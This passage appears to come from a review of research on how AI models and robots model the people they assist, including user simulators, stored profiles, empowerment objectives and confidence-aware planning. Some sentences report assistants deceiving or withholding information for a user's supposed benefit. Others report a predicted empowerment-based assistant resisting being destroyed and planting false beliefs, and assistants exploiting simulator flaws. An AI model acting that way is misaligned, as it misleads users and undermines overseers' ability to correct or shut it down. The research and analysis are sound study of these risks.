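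The second and third incentives come from treating the human's behavior as fixed. An assistant that computes its best response to that behavior may deceive the person or withhold information for their benefit, even though a person who understood the assistant could have made this unnecessary. Understanding the assistant also limits the harm from its interference. The paper proves that someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though the interference leaves them less certain. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant filters the list of versions may conclude that the missing ones don't exist.

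## Simulated users in the training of language-model assistants

Training a chat assistant on whole conversations requires far more conversations than most developers can hold with people, so many use a second language model to play the user. This *user simulator* receives a goal, and often a personality, at the start of a conversation and keeps both to the end. The developer trains or scores the assistant against it. The goal and personality together form a type that is drawn once per conversation, and the simulator is a fixed policy that reacts to the conversation so far.

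### How CollabLLM trains an assistant

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that asks about unclear requests instead of guessing. For writing tasks, their method works like this:

1. The pipeline picks an existing article as the goal. The simulated user sees it and the assistant does not.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its instructions tell it to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes, steer the chat back to its goal and "Maintain a consistent personality throughout the chat".
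3. At each turn, a model in the assistant's role proposes several replies. For each reply, the pipeline simulates three continuations of up to two more turns.
4. The pipeline scores each continuation and averages the three scores.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring replies and less likely to give low-scoring ones.

The score for a conversation t with goal g is

R(t, g) = S(t, g) − min(λ × length, 1) + I(t)

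S measures how well the result meets the goal, which for documents means how closely the wording matches the article. Length is counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so 2,000 tokens subtract 0.2. I is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

Looking two turns ahead lets a clarifying question score well, because the simulated user answers it and the next reply improves. The assistant therefore learns to plan around a user's reactions, but only for a user whose goal and habits stay constant. Wu and colleagues say their design reflects people with "evolving needs", but the simulated user's goal article never changes.

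In a study with 201 real participants, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with the untrained model. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns, and participants didn't know the assistant's name. The study therefore measured how well people work with an unfamiliar assistant, the situation in which a fixed model of the user is most likely to be adequate.

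Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) state in *MIMESIS* that they freeze the simulator and adjust only the assistant. Training therefore leaves out any change in reward that comes from people changing their behavior in response to the new assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator also supplies the reward, so its errors can distort both the conversation and the reward.

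### How simulated users differ from real ones

Tau-bench tests how an assistant handles requests from airline or shop customers, who are normally played by a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

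The simulators were easier to serve because they gave complete information early and rarely pushed back. People's messages were short 29% of the time and polite 15% of the time, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o's. Simulated users also rated the assistant more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of the assistant's human-likeness, for example, were higher by 55% of the scale. Describing these differences in a simulator's prompt made some of its habits more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

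An assistant's success rate with simulated users can be lower than its rate with people, as well as higher. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of the shop tasks with about 40 people in each of nine groups, defined by country, dialect and age. They first sorted the tasks by how often an assistant succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The first gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the assistant can fail a task five times partly through bad luck.

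The assistant also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A single simulator hides such differences. On the full set of shop tasks, the same assistant scored from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which model played the customer.

### Models trained to behave like users

Most simulators are assistant models told to act as users, although they were trained to be clear and helpful. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the human side of 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT. On 65 math and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

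No people attempted these tasks, so the lower score may not be more accurate. In the customer-service comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, UserLM-8b resembled people less than GPT-4o did (62.0 versus 71.2), apparently because it struggled with the complicated instructions.

One test by Naous and colleagues rewards a simulated user for keeping the same goal. The assistant says it can't answer a question and suggests another topic, and the simulator gets credit for refusing to switch. UserLM-8b refused 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 71.0%. The researchers have no figure for people, some of whom would presumably find the other topic more interesting.

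Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether a better simulator produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulators, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58.1% of the time.

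The researchers also tried *persona sampling*, which randomly picks a description such as "Be Impatient" for each conversation. The table shows how many items on a checklist for good answers each assistant met when answering requests from real users.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 56.6% |
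| Role-playing model, random persona | 57.7% |
| Model trained on users' messages | 61.5% |

Persona sampling gives the assistant practice with more types of user, but each simulated user stays the same type for the whole conversation. Using a larger role-playing model brought no reliable gain, while using a larger model trained on users' messages raised the last figure to 64.8%.

MIMESIS trains its user simulator in 13 awkward behaviors, such as hiding criteria, adding demands and refusing to clarify. In a test with nine unfamiliar simulated users and no people, assistants trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded on tau-bench 82–84% of the time when leading models played the user and 63.6% when people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the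 same 63.6% with people, but with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. If the figure comes from their study, part of the gap may be due to GPT-5.5 being a stronger assistant.

The tests developers use to check simulators miss many faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults, such as approving broken work or dropping the user's requirements. Each of four earlier sets of tests caught at most six, while their own caught all ten. One fault came from building a simulated user from a real person's chat log. If a poor assistant had annoyed the person, the profile recorded that response to the assistant's policy as a lasting part of the person's type, and the simulated user stayed critical even when a new assistant met every requirement.

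### Stored profiles as constant types

Assistants that save notes about their users, such as "vegetarian" or "prefers short answers", can make the same mistake. If an assistant treats these notes as certain, it models the user as a constant type and no new evidence can change that.

Suppose the profile in the two-goal example says that the user wants A, but the user now wants B and signals "B" every round. An assistant that is certain of the profile does A forever and loses 2 per round compared with one that is always right. An assistant that gives the profile a 90% chance of still being correct starts with odds of 9 to 1 on A, waits for two rounds and then does B, for a total loss of 1.

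Several benchmarks test whether language models notice that a user has changed. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which has 20 invented people and over 180 chat histories of up to 60 sessions each. Events in these people's lives change what they like, and the model has to answer according to their latest preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reported that even the best models of the time had trouble with such shifts. It expanded the test to over 1,000 invented people, who often reveal their preferences only indirectly.

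Later benchmarks use longer or more realistic records. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) builds its profiles from the social media activity of 200 real users, who averaged more than 4,000 actions each over 30 days. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests the same user at several dates, as the history grows from 3 months to 15. The answer to a question about the user's current workout routine can change between dates, and a system gets credit only if it has replaced the old answer.

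These benchmarks test whether an assistant tracks changes in the user, but the user's history is written before the test begins. The user's preferences shift because of life events or the passage of time, never because of anything the tested assistant did. A system could therefore get a perfect score without being able to represent its own influence on the user.

How much this matters depends on how fast people change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of their conversations that completed a task rose by at most 2%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.

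A profile of someone's general habits may therefore stay accurate for months, while a simulator of the average user goes out of date sooner. The study measured only broad features such as sentence length and type of task, so people's tastes or opinions could have changed without affecting the results. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, contains an unusually large share of expert users. UserLM-8b and the best simulator of Suh and colleagues were both trained on WildChat.

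### What a perfect copy of today's users would miss

Suppose a developer had a perfect copy of today's users, which would answer any message exactly as they would now. It would write short, incomplete messages, complain when users would, and use each dialect as often as they do. Suh and colleagues expect that even simulators trained on real messages will become less realistic as training changes the assistant and its conversations become less like the recorded ones, and that the assistant can learn to exploit the unrealistic replies. A perfect copy would not have this problem.

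The copy would still behave like people who are used to today's assistants. People learn what a new assistant does well and change how they write to it, as the DALL-E 3 users did when they wrote longer prompts. Their opinion of it changes too. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. A simulator that starts every conversation afresh can't reproduce these changes. A copy that remembered earlier sessions and learned from them as people do could reproduce some of them if the developer simulated months of use, but it would still miss what people hear about the assistant from friends or the news.

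The only remedy Suh and colleagues suggest for this part of the gap is to release the assistant, record how people use it and retrain the simulator. This brings back the cost of collecting human data, and each round of retraining may change users' behavior again.

Simulators are still worth using because they allow experiments that would be too expensive to run with people. To build their training data for documents, Wu and colleagues compared replies at 2,303 points in conversations. They compared at least two replies at each point and simulated three continuations per reply, for a total of at least 13,818 continuations. In their user study, they paid people $10 for a conversation that lasted 28 minutes on average. A developer can also test two assistants with the same simulated user, or change only the user's patience to see the effect.

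A simulator can imitate people poorly and still compare systems correctly. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. But its judgments of search results ranked search systems in nearly the same order as those of professional assessors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

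That check can catch a poor simulator, but it will miss changes that take longer than the check lasts. An assistant can score well with simulated users who neither form expectations about it nor change, then do worse with people who use it every day. CollabLLM's training rewards clarifying questions because the simulated user answers them, and each simulated user is meeting the assistant for the first time. Some real participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. Someone who experienced this every day might start ignoring the questions, while the simulated users would keep answering them.

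## Assistants that depend less on a model of the human

Developers can't perfectly model the people who will use an assistant before releasing it, but they can try to build one whose performance suffers less when its model of those people is wrong.

### Learning which responses pay off

An assistant that sees its rewards can learn what to do without first working out how people choose. In the repeated assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's preference can differ in each of T rounds. The human acts first, the assistant responds, and both see their shared reward, which is between 0 and 1. The assistant learns separately for each human action which response gives the highest reward.

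*Assistance regret* compares the result with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, where one policy gives a human action for each preference and the other gives a response to each human action:

regret = c × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

The algorithms in the paper achieve c = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Their regret grows more slowly than T, so in the long run they earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

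The 63% reflects how hard it is to find a good pair. With ten preferences and ten actions on each side, there are 10²⁰ pairs. But the search can focus on the assistant's policy, which works like a menu of the results of each human action. The human then picks the best item for the current preference. A new item adds less to a long menu than to a short one, because it helps only when it beats everything already there. Because of this property, called *submodularity*, an algorithm can solve an easier problem, in which the menu can contain fractions of items, and then choose whole items at random. If the fractions of the items that suit a preference add up to one, the random choice can miss them all with a probability of almost 1/e, or about 37%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which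 few computer scientists expect.

In the two-goal example, this guarantee would be weak even if the assistant could see its payoffs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right action is worth 1, waiting 0.75 and the wrong action 0. The best pair earns 1 per round, so the guarantee is 0.63, less than the 0.75 an assistant would earn by always waiting. The algorithms may do better, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

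The guarantee also requires a lot of the human, who has to run an algorithm too. Before each round, this algorithm uses all the human's past preferences to choose a pair of policies, and the human follows the human policy in that pair. The algorithm changes the pair only about √T times, which gives the assistant time to learn the right responses after each change. The assistant needs no model of the human because the proof assumes the human follows this algorithm.

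If a real person acts differently from the model, the assistant can still do nearly as well as the best slowly changing responses to that person's actions. But this comparison ignores how the person would have acted with a different assistant. This is also why the seller deceived by a patient buyer passed the usual test.

Learning is also slow. The shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If both sides start with a shared random string, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many. The string gives them a code in which the human can describe a new assistant policy through a sequence of actions, so the assistant can adopt it without trial and error. Nobody knows whether a pair can learn this fast without agreeing on a code first.

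### Widening what a person can do

Another approach is to help people without working out what they want. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later:

I(actions; later state) = H(later state) − H(later state | actions)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The original definition takes the highest value that any way of choosing actions could give. Someone who can reliably reach any of eight places has 3 bits of empowerment.

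*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared maximizing empowerment with inferring goals. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that considered two possible goals, including the right one, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal wasn't among those it considered, it succeeded 55% of the time. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving the assistant no further evidence. An assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

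The researchers also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a computer copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot hovered, because a steady craft is easy to control.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), use *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions people actually take rather than the best they could take. In one Overcooked kitchen, their assistant scored 91 with a simulated human, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69, so the reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline. The researchers also prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum for the human's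 average reward if the planning horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, that every state is reachable and that people's rewards are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee therefore applies to an average over people who might want anything, not to any particular person.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to programming. Its assistant learns to complete code as long as a language model can easily predict the next part, then stop so the programmer can make the next real decision. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain part of the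 difference.

This method still relies on a model of the human, because the language model has to predict what the programmer would write. In the main simulations, a completion needed a probability of at least 80%. After a pilot study with people, the researchers used a cutoff of about 6%.

Empowerment doesn't measure whether a person's influence gets them what they want. In the two-goal example, an assistant that does A after an "A" signal and B after a "B" signal gives the person 1 bit of influence over its action and earns 0.6 on average. An assistant that does the opposite also gives the person 1 bit, but earns −0.6. It is useful only to people who discover that they have to reverse their signals. Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits where a family can go on vacation, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people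 from having children.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the standard measure ignores people's goals and mistakes. They propose

power = log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over all possible goals g

where C(g) is the person's chance of reaching goal g, discounted for delay. Suppose someone picks from a menu and is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to choose the item they want as any other single item. A menu of six gives them 1.09 bits of power and a menu of 20 only 0.65, because they make more mistakes with the longer one. The standard measure would favor the longest possible menu.

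To calculate C(g), however, the assistant needs a model of how people pursue every goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham let people adapt to what the assistant has done but not to its policy, so theirs is also a fixed-policy model. They predict that such an assistant would usually prevent people from destroying it, and might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. They have not yet tested the method in experiments.

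Empowering one person can take power from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that helped a user while a bystander moved about the same grid. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27–56% of layouts, depending on which actions it could take. An assistant that inferred the user's goal was no safer. It reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49–96% of layouts, with the highest rate when it could freeze the bystander.

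*Who's in Charge?* (2026) defines empowerment differently, as acting in line with one's own values. An assistant could offer someone many options and still fail to empower them if it pushed them toward a choice they didn't believe in. But checking for this requires knowing the person's values, and the other measures were meant to avoid that requirement.

### Doubting the model

An assistant can keep its model of the human and monitor how well it predicts what the human does. In the models of noisy choice used earlier, a person with a higher β picks the better action more reliably. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) instead treats β as the robot's confidence in its model. When people do things that are unlikely under the model, β falls and the predictions spread out, so the robot plans for a wider range of movements.

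In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot infers the person's goal and β together. Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance from the table. Every goal it considers predicts the push badly, so the robot infers a low β for all of them and can avoid settling on whichever wrong goal fits best.

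This method misses errors that fit one of the hypotheses. In the two-goal example, the assistant that allowed for random signals was already using a version of this method, with random signaling as the low-confidence case. That assistant becomes more confident when someone always sends "A" to hide their goal or consistently reverses their signals. Bobu and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't take the robot's response into account.

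*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. Its self-driving car infers whether another driver is a leader (who expects the car to give way) or a follower (who will make room for it). The car also infers how much to trust this model. It ignores movements to which the model assigns a very low probability and guards against the worst of the rest. If the other driver stops behaving as predicted, the car goes back to guarding against anything the other vehicle could physically do. On recorded traffic, this method was less cautious than standard safety methods, although the recorded drivers couldn't react to the car.

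A *restricted best response* applies similar caution to the reward. The assistant chooses the policy that does best against its model of the human, among those that lose little if the model is wrong. One way to find such a policy is to assume that the human follows the model with probability p and otherwise behaves in the worst possible way. In the two-goal example, acting on the first signal instead of waiting gains 0.1 if the signal is right 80% of the time and loses 1.5 if it is always wrong, so the assistant should act only if p is above about 94%. If the designer assumes that the signals are at worst random, the possible loss is 0.5 and the threshold drops to about 83%.

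Assuming the worst case is usually too pessimistic in an assistance game, because the human wants the same outcome as the assistant and has no reason to cause the greatest possible harm. Caution also requires a safe alternative. Waiting earns 0.5 here, but an assistant that someone relies on to move around may have no harmless option.

### When correct advice makes things worse

Even an assistant that knows exactly what someone wants needs to know how they make decisions. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a task that has two choices. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, and would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

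The best plan is to go right twice, so the assistant suggests "right" each time. Suppose the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. Their average reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

which is below the 0.5 they earn alone whenever α is between 0 and one half. At α = 0.25 it is 0.44, because the assistant sometimes persuades them to take the risky route and then fails to persuade them to finish it safely. A better assistant would suggest "left" to anyone who accepts less than half of its suggestions.

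Dieckow and Murena's own assistant estimates how often the user accepts advice and what the user does after rejecting it. In a simulated grid, when users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, it did significantly better than an assistant that always suggested the best move. Overestimating the acceptance rate hurt performance most. When acceptance fell over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. The researchers have not yet tested it with people, who might accept more advice once they see that it is good.

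### Tests that tell the failures apart

A designer can test the fixed-policy model by tracking its prediction error, but the raw error can mislead. In the two-goal example, responsive users' signals are right 70% of the time when the assistant waits and 90% when it acts. Suppose the designer assigns the users' goals, so the right signals are known. A model fitted to users of the waiting assistant has an error of 0.88 bits per signal for those users and 0.64 for users of the acting assistant. The error falls, although a model fitted to the users of the acting assistant would do better still, with an error of 0.47. The useful measure is the *excess error* over a model refitted to the same people, which here is 0.17 bits per signal.

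If excess error grows while people use the same assistant, they are changing in a way the model doesn't allow for. Some changes take a long time to detect. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) gives the example of someone in the corner of a room, where every possible move is consistent with heading for the door. A robot can't tell that they are going somewhere else until they have more room to move.

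To find out whether people respond to the assistant's policy, the designer can randomly give some users a new assistant while others keep the old one, so that changes over time affect both groups. The most revealing action is each user's first, after they learn which assistant they have but before it has done anything. If people follow a fixed policy with memory, the groups' first actions should not differ, because their histories are identical. The music-player experiment came close to this test, because people heard randomly chosen songs but received different descriptions of the algorithm.

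The designer also needs to measure results with people unlike those in the training data, because some failures produce no excess error. Someone who reverses every signal is as predictable as someone who doesn't, so only the outcome shows that the assistant has misunderstood them. The results should include pairings of assistant and person that work badly. Du and colleagues paired each copilot with every simulated pilot, but their main table gives only the best copilot's score for each pilot and omits how badly the others did.

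| What is wrong | Excess error with the same assistant | Excess error after a change of assistant | Results with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out some kinds of people | High from the start for those people | No further rise | Worse for those people |
| People change for their own reasons | Grows | Grows equally in both groups | No worse at first |
| People respond to the assistant's policy | Can stay low | Rises only with the new assistant | Depends on what they know about it |
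| Some people use signals the opposite way | Low | Low | Worse for those people |

If the assistant itself is gradually changing people, excess error may grow at different rates in the two groups. A trial can detect this only if both assistants stay in use for as long as the change takes.
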